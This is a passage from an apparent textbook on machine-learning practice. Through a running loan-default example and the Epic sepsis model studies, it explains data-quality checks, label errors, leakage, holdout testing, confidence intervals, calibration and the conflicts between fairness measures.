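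Rules also have gaps, so some faults go unnoticed. When one is found, Glock and colleagues' system gives the faulty record to a language model, which drafts rules to catch similar records. A draft can mistakenly require the fault instead of forbidding it, for instance by requiring every street to be called "Unknown", so filters remove drafts that don't run, are wrong, apply too narrowly or repeat another rule. In tests on five datasets, the remaining rules worked on new data without false alarms, although some types of error were harder to catch than others. Elsewhere, much of the work is still manual. *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) finds that current tools help people write rules but leave them to translate requirements into checks that run.

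### A unit change that passes the type check

Suppose the company that supplies the lender's income data switches from monthly to annual figures without telling anyone. An applicant who earns 2,000 a month now appears to earn 24,000 a month. Loan payments of 600 a month would take up 30% of this person's income, but the model calculates 2.5%. If the error led the lender to approve 80 extra loans a day with an average default risk of 10%, it would lose an average of 175 on each, or 14,000 a day.

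The type check passes because 24,000 is a number. The value also passes the range check, which accepts anything from 0 to 200,000 because someone set the limit high enough to allow for a company director's bonus. The range check might hold back one record a day, from a very high earner whose figure looks like a typing error.

The distribution check compares the day's 330 or so applications with those from earlier days. The median income is normally about 2,800, with a standard deviation of about 80 from day to day. Today it is 33,600, nearly 400 standard deviations higher. That is exactly 12 times the usual figure, so the data engineer can guess, before opening a file, that annual incomes have replaced monthly ones. The stopping rule on approval rates would have caught the fault too, but only after the lender had approved the loans.

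If the change affected only one bank's customers, who make up 10% of applicants, the median would rise to about 2,960, a rise of two standard deviations that chance alone produces every month or two. But the share of applicants with incomes above 10,000 would jump from 1% to about 11%, or from three people a day to 36. The lender should therefore track the extremes as well as the median, and track each supplier separately.

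### Contracts and lineage

The supplier made a reasonable change, but nobody had told it that a model depended on the old unit. A data contract is an agreement between the team or company that produces data and those who use it. It sets out what each column means, its unit and allowed values, how often the data arrives, who is responsible for it and how much notice they must give before changing it. The lender's contract might define income as gross monthly income before bonuses and require 30 days' notice of changes. Much of a contract can be written as a file that software uses to check the data before it leaves the producer, who is best placed to fix a fault.

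Contracts matter because a team's responsibility tends to end when it hands data to the next team. Gopinath and colleagues heard from practitioners whose teams each owned a source, a model or a check, but nobody owned the whole chain. A defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Contracts cover the handovers, but someone still has to be in charge of the chain. At the lender, that could be the data scientist responsible for the loan model.

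A lineage record shows where a piece of data came from, what changed it and where it went. If the lender discovers the unit change in May, it needs to know which file first contained annual figures, which applications the model scored using those figures, and whether anyone has since retrained a model on that data. Without this record, staff would have to search by hand for every applicant who received a wrong decision.

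*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) extends the chain for systems that act on information, so that it runs from the source data through retrieval and inference to the decision, the action and its effects. The lender's assistant needs this because it reads policy documents when it answers, so an outdated document can mislead a customer even if the training data is perfect. If an assistant keeps notes between tasks, those notes are another source of faults. One architect told Gopinath and colleagues about a coding agent that responded strangely until someone cleared its corrupted memory. Only three of the 16 interviewees discussed agent memory in depth, so it is too early to say how common this problem is.

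### Wrong labels

Errors in the labels, the target values recorded for past cases, matter most when the outcome is rare. If staff wrongly record 1% of the lender's 5,700 good loans a month as defaults, they add 57 false defaults to the 300 real ones, so 16% of recorded defaults are wrong.

Even the test sets that researchers use to compare models contain many wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used sets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used trained models to flag examples whose recorded label looked improbable, then showed all or a sample of the flagged examples to five crowd workers each. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. On average, about half of the flagged examples were errors, which put the error rate across the ten sets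 at 3.3% or more. That figure is a minimum because nobody checked the examples the models had not flagged.

Northcutt and colleagues found errors in about 6% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, the best-known image set. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel the whole validation set and found errors in about 12%. The difference may be partly because they also revised the definitions of some classes. They had expected to write the guidelines once, but had to keep revising them as new edge cases appeared. In an earlier case study on difficult images, annotators accepted or incorporated GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases where it differed from theirs. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models label better together than either does alone.

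Wrong labels don't always change which model looks best. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting them left the ranking of models on ImageNet unchanged. But the larger models were better at reproducing systematic labeling mistakes, and a 6% increase in mislabeled examples would have let a small model beat a larger one on the corrected labels. A lender should therefore check its default records before comparing a complex model with a simple scorecard.

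A model can find wrong labels efficiently, but it misses errors it has learned from the same kind of labels. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that his team re-examines the training examples on which its model does worst. The team also needs to check a random sample, for which difficult examples are a poor substitute. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that strict filters for images that models get wrong select mostly mislabeled images and scenes with several objects.

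Human checkers also miss errors. In the same study, an annotator judged 30 images whose correct labels the researchers knew. The annotator never called a correct label wrong, but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If the lender's reviewer is equally lenient and finds 10 wrong labels in a sample of 200, the estimated error rate is about 7% (the observed 5% divided by 0.71). Thirty images are too few to estimate the 29% precisely, but mixing some known cases into any label review takes little work.

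### People and outcomes missing from the data

A dataset can be correct in every row and still leave out the most important cases. A product owner told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe collisions destroy the vehicle hardware that records crash data. The team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the 10% that account for 95% of fatal accidents. Only comparing the data with an outside source, such as police records, would reveal the gap.

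The lender can compare its training data with its current applicants by age, region, type of work and channel. It may lack data on ethnicity or health, which is also a problem when measuring bias. If it finds only a dozen self-employed borrowers, generating a thousand artificial ones won't help much because, as one of Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees explained, synthetic examples cluster around the few real ones they come from. Others found artificial data useful for rare driving scenarios, where engineers know what the scene should contain, but the lender doesn't know in advance which self-employed people will repay.

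A gap that is harder to fill comes from the lender's own decisions, since it never finds out whether the 4,000 people it refuses each month would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose officers approved self-employed applicants only if they brought a convincing letter from an accountant, and 4% of those approved defaulted. A model trained without the letters would learn that self-employed applicants are low-risk, although the default rate might be 12% if all of them were approved.

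Fraud teams have the same problem because they find fraud only where they look. Say the lender's team inspects the 300 most suspicious of 10,000 applications and finds 60 frauds. It doesn't know how many of the other 9,700 are fraudulent. If it inspects 200 of those at random and finds two frauds, it can estimate that the 9,700 contain about 97, more than the 60 it caught first. That estimate rests on only two cases, so the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 350. At half an hour per file, the random inspection takes 100 hours.

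A lender can do the equivalent by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it approves 100 of them a month and their average risk of default is 15%. Using the earlier figures, the lender loses an average of 387.50 per loan (0.15 × 4,000 − 0.85 × 250), or 465,000 over a year. That is nearly half of what it would gain in a year from a new model that avoided 20 defaults a month. After waiting another twelve months, the lender learns the default rate among refused applicants to within about two percentage points. About 180 borrowers would also default, with lasting damage to their credit records, and rules on responsible lending may forbid some of the loans.

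Restricting the experiment to people just above the cut-off makes it cheaper. At an average risk of 8%, the lender would lose only 90 per loan on average, or 108,000 a year for the same number of loans. Smaller loans would further reduce the cost and the harm. But the lender would still know nothing about people with much higher scores.

Other remedies avoid new loans but need stronger assumptions. If the lender assigns files to officers at random, it can see how the extra people approved by lenient officers repay, but it learns nothing about applicants whom every officer refuses. Credit bureau records may show how refused applicants repaid another lender, though perhaps on different terms. The lender can also estimate their outcomes from similar people it approved, but this fails when officers acted on something outside the data, such as the accountant's letter. Lending to a small random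 sample of applicants near the cut-off and using bureau records for everyone else is probably the best compromise for this lender.

### Article 10 and data "free of errors"

Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes many of these checks a legal duty for high-risk systems, on the same delayed timetable as Article 14. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) matches its provisions with the checks that engineers already use. Developers must assess whether their datasets are suitable, look for possible biases, and reduce them. The data used for training, validation and testing must be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors, and must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant for.

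Papers differ on how strictly to read "free of errors". Glock and colleagues describe it as an unqualified requirement. The Act includes the qualifier "to the best extent possible", and Wang, Irion and colleagues interpret the law as requiring data good enough for the context, not absolute accuracy. The wording supports their reading, and the ImageNet work shows why a literal one would be unworkable, since researchers were still correcting its 2012 labels in 2026. But "the best extent possible" is more demanding than "good enough", and it does not specify how much a company must spend to remove the next error.

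What counts as an error also depends on the purpose. A careful engineer might delete dusty eye images, but a clinic's model needs to learn from them. The GDPR also limits how complete the data can be, because it allows companies to process only the personal data they need. The lender can't collect applicants' medical histories just to fill gaps in its records.

A lender preparing for Article 10 should therefore record its measured error rate for each important column and for the default label, how it took the sample, and what another round of correction would cost. It should also estimate how many loan decisions the remaining errors could change. A wrong phone number may change none, while the 57 false defaults could shift the cut-off for thousands of applicants.

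## Testing a predictive model before release

Once the data are in order, the team tests the model on past cases to estimate how well it will predict new ones after release. The estimate will be too high if the model has already learned something about the test cases, or if they are easier to predict than the new ones.

### Splitting by time, person and site

The team trains the model on part of its past data and keeps the rest as a holdout set for testing. A random split is the quickest way to divide the data, but it is adequate only if future applicants will resemble past ones. The lender's model will score later applications, many from new customers and perhaps some from new regions.

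The test loans stand in for later applications, so they must be more recent than the training loans. There must also be a gap between the two sets, because it takes twelve months to learn whether a loan counts as a default. Suppose the test covers loans made from January 2025 onward. A lender releasing a model that month would have known the full outcomes only of loans made before January 2024, so the training data must stop there, and loans made during 2024 go into neither set. If the team trained on them anyway, the model could learn from a wave of layoffs in mid-2025 that nobody could have foreseen when the lender made the first test loans.

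For the test data to represent new customers, the team must keep all of one person's loans together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the model may match a borrower to their earlier loan by an unusual combination of age, employer and address, and repeat what it learned from that loan.

A model that will be used in new places needs to be tested on data from places left out of its training. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for one sepsis model at nine US hospitals. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a positive case above a negative one) ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. If a lender has no plans to expand, though, holding out whole regions would understate how well its model will perform.

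### Leakage

Even a careful split can fail if the data include information that will not be available when the model is used. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, sort this problem, called leakage, into eight types, any of which the lender could encounter.

| Type of leakage | How it could happen at the lender |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The team scores the model on the loans it learned from |
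| Joint preparation | Missing incomes get an average calculated from all loans, including the test loans |
| Joint choice of inputs | The team picks the 40 columns most closely related to default, then splits the data |
| Duplicates | The same loan appears in both sets under two reference numbers |
| Illegitimate inputs | One column counts reminder letters, which only late payers receive |
| Wrong order in time | The model trains on loans made after the test loans |
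| Related cases | A couple's two loans are on opposite sides of the split |
| Biased selection | The test leaves out loans with incomplete records |

Data on reminder letters would make the model look very accurate in testing but would be useless in practice, since no applicant has received a letter yet. The best defense against this kind of leakage is to check whether the values in every column were recorded before the loan decision. A result much better than expected is also a reason to look for leakage.

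Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the updated list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes only known errors, so it can't show how common leakage is. In the reviews that give both the number of papers examined and the number affected, the affected share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in neuroimaging to all 17 in satellite imaging. In law, it was 156 of 171. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect the total is a vast underestimate, according to AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*. Most of the fields on the list are medical, and they attribute this to researchers in medicine checking published work more closely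 than those in other fields do.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in four. All four had reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Each missing value is estimated from other rows, so this can leak information between the two sets. Two other papers misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in, and the fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

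Nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, so a validator who sees only a written report could miss similar errors. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet", in which developers argue point by point that their test is free of leakage. They believe it would have exposed the problem in all four papers. A developer can still fill in the sheet wrongly, so the validator needs the code and data to check it.

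### The lender's test

Suppose the lender tests its candidate model on 5,000 past loans, of which 250 defaulted. The model flags 600 of them for refusal.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 4,300 | 4,400 |
| Total | 250 | 4,750 | 5,000 |

Recall is 60%, because the model flags 150 of the 250 people who did not repay. Precision is 25%, because those 150 are among 600 people flagged. The false positive rate is 9.5%, because the model flags 450 of the 4,750 people who repaid. The lender had approved all 5,000 people, so the results may not hold for the kind of applicant it used to refuse.

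Accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, is a poor guide here. The model correctly classifies 4,450 loans, or 89%, while a rule that flags nobody would correctly classify 95%. But if each default costs the lender 4,000 and each wrongly refused customer costs 250, flagging nobody would cost 1,000,000, compared with 512,500 for the model's mistakes.

The ten-factor scorecard is a tougher baseline. Say it also flags 600 loans and catches 140 defaults, ten fewer than the model. Both catch 120 of the same defaults, the model alone catches another 30, and the scorecard alone catches another 20. If they were equally good, which one caught each of those 50 defaults would be a coin toss, and a gap of ten or more would occur by chance in about one test in five. Even if the gap is real, it is only 12 defaults a month, and management wanted at least 20. On this evidence, the lender should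 use the scorecard.

### Confidence intervals and small groups

A different sample of 5,000 loans would have given a slightly different recall. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of defaults)

which here gives 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 250), or about six points either way. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 66%. The formula divides by the 250 defaults, because the 4,750 loans that people repaid say nothing about how many defaults the model catches.

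If a group of 400 borrowers, such as the self-employed, has 20 defaults and the model catches 12 of them, recall is again 60%, but the uncertainty is about 21 points either way. The model might catch four in five of this group's defaults, or fewer than two in five. If the lender requires a recall of at least 50% in every group, it can't tell from this test whether the model meets that requirement for the self-employed. A full year's lending of 72,000 loans would include about 288 defaults in the same group and cut the uncertainty to under six points. Until the lender has tested the model on that much data, it could leave decisions about self-employed applicants to its officers.

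Subgroups with very few positive cases can also produce confidence intervals that look precise. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions, only one patient had sepsis under each of two definitions. The AUC for this group was 0.04 (interval 0.03 to 0.05) under one definition and 0.80 (0.78 to 0.81) under the other. The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly redrawing cases at random from the same data. Redrawing can't add a second patient with sepsis, so the intervals reflect little more than chance variation among patients without it. Every subgroup result should therefore include the number of positive cases.

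Repeated cases have a similar effect. If one borrower defaults on three loans in the same month, the lender has learned about only one person's finances. Dutta and colleagues accounted for this by considering which visits belonged to the same patient.

### Calibration in practice

To check calibration, the team sorts the test loans into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share that defaulted. The bands near the cut-off matter most. The lender's release criteria block the model if more than 7% of the applicants it scored at 5–6% go on to default. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 test loans are in that band. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the expected number of defaults is 11, and the rule allows up to 14. Such a model would still fail by chance about one time in seven, and if the true default rate in the band were 8%, the model would still pass about one time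 in three. If the team tested a year's loans, with about 2,900 in the band, a well-calibrated model would almost never fail.

Errors further from the cut-off may do no harm. If the 600 flagged loans had an average score of 34%, the model predicted 204 defaults, but only 150 happened. The model overestimated the risk, but the lender would still refuse most of these applicants at the observed rate of 25%. The error would matter if the lender started to set interest rates by score. The team can correct it by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed default rates, using loans it will not need for the final test.

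Some models produce scores that are not meant as probabilities. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 on their sepsis model did not mean a 60% risk. When they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was at least five percentage points under every definition of sepsis. That gap is large, given that at most 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. A team has to check ranking as well as calibration, because a model that gave every patient a risk of 2.9% would have almost no calibration error but would not help doctors identify which patients were at higher risk.

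### Stress tests

An ordinary test shows how the model does on typical days, while a stress test deliberately changes the inputs or conditions. The lender could blank out "years in current job" for all 5,000 loans and count how many decisions change. That test would have shown in advance how much damage the phone-app fault could do. The lender could also multiply incomes by 12, or raise one applicant's income and check that the predicted risk doesn't go up.

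The team should also vary the default rate. If defaults fell to 2.5% while recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the model would catch 75 of 125 defaults and wrongly flag about 462 people. Precision would drop from 25% to 14% without any change in the model. If defaults rose to 10%, precision would improve to 41%, but the model would miss 200 defaults instead of 100. Recessions also change who defaults, so the team should test on loans from a bad year if it has them.

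### A final holdout, used once

When a team tests many versions of a model on the same data and keeps the best, the winner's measured recall is, on average, higher than its true recall. Suppose the team tests 20 versions on the same 250 defaults, and each has a true recall of 60%. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best one will show a recall of about 66% on average. Real versions tend to make similar errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller.

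The lender therefore needs three sets of loans: one for training, one for comparing versions, and a final holdout that the team uses once, after choosing the version and the cut-off. The final holdout is the year of loans named in the release criteria. The validator should keep it, because a developer with access to it will eventually be tempted to look.

If the model fails, the team will want to fix it and test it again. By then the team knows something about the holdout, even if only that self-employed borrowers did badly, so a second test on the same loans would overstate the model's performance. The lender can build a new holdout by waiting, since another 6,000 loans reach twelve months old every month, but a hospital studying a rare disease may have to wait years for enough new cases.

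### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes software for patient records and sells predictive models with it. In 2018 it released a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis, which doctors need to treat early. The model updates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient several times an hour and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold that the hospital sets. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on data from three sites.

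In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, in Fierce Healthcare, reports that at the hospital's own threshold the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Precision was 12%, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, whom doctors had not treated in time.

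Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the difference to how Epic had labeled sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict the cases doctors notice, at the time they notice them. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

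Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to flag as many potential cases as possible, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. The threshold argument is weak because AUC measures performance across all thresholds, and a higher one would have missed more than 67% of cases. Later results for a tuned version suggest that the argument about tuning is stronger.

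In a larger study of the same model, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined when the model made its correct predictions, using data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
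| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids or certain lab tests. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so the model was probably detecting, in part, the doctors' own suspicion. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. The information was available when the model ran, but an alert that follows the doctor's order is little help to the doctor. Some of the drop may also come from early predictions being based on less data. Epic responded that other organizations had published evidence of the model's positive effect on patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A model can improve care even if it ranks patients poorly, for example by making staff more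 watchful, but a separate study would have to test for that effect.

Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the first version and found an AUC of 0.65, well below the range Epic had reported. Their review also shows that a developer's figures can be right. Outside studies of Epic's index for identifying patients likely to deteriorate found an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported.

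In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain or tune on their own patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and a 2025 study of 35,076 emergency-department visits measured 0.90. Three more evaluations followed in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The table shows the results of all three evaluations per hospital visit, using the Sepsis-3 definition.

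| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Tuned, alerts live | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Locally trained, silent | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Not tuned, silent | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version is clearly better at ranking patients. On the same patients, Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which more than 100 health care organizations were still using in August 2025. Most alerts from the second version are still false, largely because sepsis is rare. The site with the best AUC, 0.92, had a precision of 20%, while a site with an AUC of 0.85 reached 26% because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many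 patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

An AUC also depends on which patients the test includes. In about two-thirds of the visits Dutta and colleagues studied, the patient went home from the emergency department, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. When only patients admitted through the emergency department were counted, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues' study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because the patients became septic within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Those patients also need treatment, although Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage.

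Tuttle and colleagues found the largest gap when they changed what counted as one case. The usual method compares a patient's highest score before sepsis with the highest scores of patients who never developed it. When they evaluated the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24. Muting the model for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alert could block a later correct one. The other two evaluations found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they counted individual predictions within 4 to 12 hours, so the 0.62 may be partly due to the untuned version or the hour-by-hour method.

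Silent testing, in which the model runs but nobody sees its scores, prevents the model from influencing the labels used to evaluate it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after staff order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it helps create the label that makes the model's prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although sepsis rates did not change at their sites when the new version went live. Their study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives.

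### How many hospitals test their models

Few hospitals can run studies like these, but many do some testing. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, which covered the study by Nong and colleagues (2025).

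*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and for bias from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 82% of hospitals tested at least a few models for accuracy and 74% did so for bias. Among independent hospitals, 41% tested all or most models for accuracy and 31% for bias, compared with 76% and 62% of hospitals that belong to a larger system.

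About half of the hospitals contacted in 2024 responded, usually through the chief information officer. Of the respondents using predictive models, 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. The survey had no question about how good the tests were. A hospital that calculated one AUC on all predictions up to discharge could truthfully report that it had tested for accuracy, but it would have seen 0.87 where Kamran and colleagues found 0.47.

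### Release checklists

Checklists help teams remember tests they might otherwise skip when the headline result is good. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential checklist from Google, sets out 28 tests and monitoring needs drawn from experience with production systems. They cover data, the model, the infrastructure and monitoring. The data tests include checking whether inputs are the same in training and in use, and whether each input is useful enough to justify the resources it takes. The model tests include comparing the model with a simpler one and checking its quality on important groups of cases. A team earns half a point for a test it does by hand and a full point for one that runs automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so excellent data tests can't make up for missing monitoring.

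Newer checklists are more specialized. US banks can organize their tests around the three parts of validation in SR 26-2. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, as did Dutta and colleagues. For science in general, 19 researchers led by Narayanan and Kapoor have published 32 recommended practices, described in Princeton University's *Science has AI problem, group says they can fix it*. Automated data validation now performs many of the data checks that Breck and colleagues listed.

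A checklist can make a team state its choices, but others can still dispute them. The two sepsis studies that followed TRIPOD+AI still differed on whether to run the model silently and what recall to target. The lender's team would have to justify similar choices to its validator, starting with which loans it counted and what cutoff date it chose for the training data.

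## Measuring and reducing bias

A model that passes its tests overall can still make more mistakes about one group of people than about another. The lender's release criteria left space for a limit on such differences, but the team must decide which difference to measure before it can set one. The common measures often give conflicting results, and when two groups default at different rates, no realistic model can score equally for both groups on all of them.

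### Five measures and the harms they reveal

Suppose the lender tests a model on two groups of 1,000 past borrowers, both riskier than its average customer. A hundred people defaulted in group A and 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and defaulted (true positives, TP) | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged but repaid (false positives, FP) | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged but defaulted (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 80 |
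| Not flagged and repaid (true negatives, TN) | 840 | 680 |

The team can calculate each of the usual measures separately for each group.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | What a gap between groups means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 12% | 24% | The lender refuses one group more often, whatever the reason |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 6.7% | 15% | Reliable borrowers in one group lose more loans |
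| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% | More people in one group get loans they can't repay |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% | 50% | A flag is weaker evidence against people in one group |
| Calibration | Share who defaulted among people with the same score | Needs the scores | Needs the scores | The same score stands for different risks |

Selection here means being picked out for refusal. In hiring, it usually means getting the job, so a high selection rate is good for the group.

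The model has similar recall and precision across the groups, but its false positive rate, the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags, is more than twice as high in group B.

### Why the measures conflict

The gap follows from the other numbers. If a share p of a group of N people defaults, the model catches recall × p × N of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who repaid gives

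false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

The false positive rate is 0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6, or 6.7%, for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6, or 15%, for group B. When precision and recall are equal across groups, only p / (1 − p) can differ, so unequal default rates force unequal false positive rates. The lender could lower group B's rate to 6.7% only by giving up equal recall or equal precision. If precision stayed at 50%, recall in group B would have to fall to 27%. If recall stayed at 60%, precision in group B would have to rise to 69%, and a flag would be correct more often in group B than in group A.

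The formula comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which used it to explain a dispute over the COMPAS risk score. The news organization ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that the scores were also equally well calibrated for both groups.

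Chouldechova examined the same records, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that each side was right about its own measure. Precision was about equal for the two groups at any cut-off of 4 or higher on the ten-point scale, but error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs. In the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended within two years. With those rates, equal precision and equal recall would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. COMPAS also had higher recall for Black defendants, which widened the gap.

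Choosing a different cut-off can't solve the problem, and neither can dropping the cut-off and using only the scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked for scores that are calibrated within each group, with the same average score for defaulters in both groups and the same average for people who repay. Call those two averages x and y. Calibrated scores average out to the group's default rate, so in the lender's example

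0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1 for group A

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 for group B

The fairness criteria conflict unless the model predicts every case perfectly or both groups default at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof holds no matter who or what produces the scores, so a lender that replaced the model with loan officers would face the same conflict.

### Choosing a measure to suit the decision

Neither paper says which measure to prefer. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that the harm depends on what happens to the people a model flags. If a flag leads to a refusal or a longer sentence, the false positive rate matters most, because false positives harm people for something they would not have done. If a flag brings help, as in the health program that used predicted cost to choose patients, low recall is more harmful because it leaves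 sick people without care. Equal selection rates can make sense in hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Two of these measures are especially important for the loan model. Officers see the score, so a given score should mean the same thing for every group. The false positive rate also matters, because a false positive can lead officers to refuse a reliable applicant. The lender can set a limit for each of these two measures and report the others. It should choose the limits before it sees any results, as with the other release criteria.

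Another reply to the impossibility result is that the recorded rates may be wrong. Data on reoffending usually record arrests, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded rate is too high. A model can then look well calibrated when it is checked against the biased record. The lender's records are also incomplete, because they don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid, and no fairness formula corrects for either problem.

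The conflict can be small when the two groups' default rates are close. If the rates were 10% and 11%, the false positive rates would be 6.7% and 7.4%, which most lenders could accept. Better information also helps. If it raised both recall and precision to 90% at the original default rates, the false positive rates would be 1.1% and 2.5%. Group B's rate would still be 2.25 times group A's, but the lender would wrongly flag 20 of its 800 reliable borrowers instead of 120. Before adjusting a model, a team should therefore check whether the model lacks data that would separate good and bad risks in the group it serves worst.

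### Reducing bias before, during and after training

A team can intervene in the data, in the training or in the decisions. Each option has a price.

**Reweighting the data** makes some past cases count more than others in training. The lender could give defaulters in group A a weight of 1.5 and those in group B a weight of 0.75, and make small changes in the opposite direction for people who repaid. Both groups would then have the same default rate in the weighted data, 15%, so the model would be less likely to treat signs of belonging to group B as signs of risk. The method takes little extra computation and works with most kinds of model, and the lender does not need to know an applicant's group when the model makes a decision.

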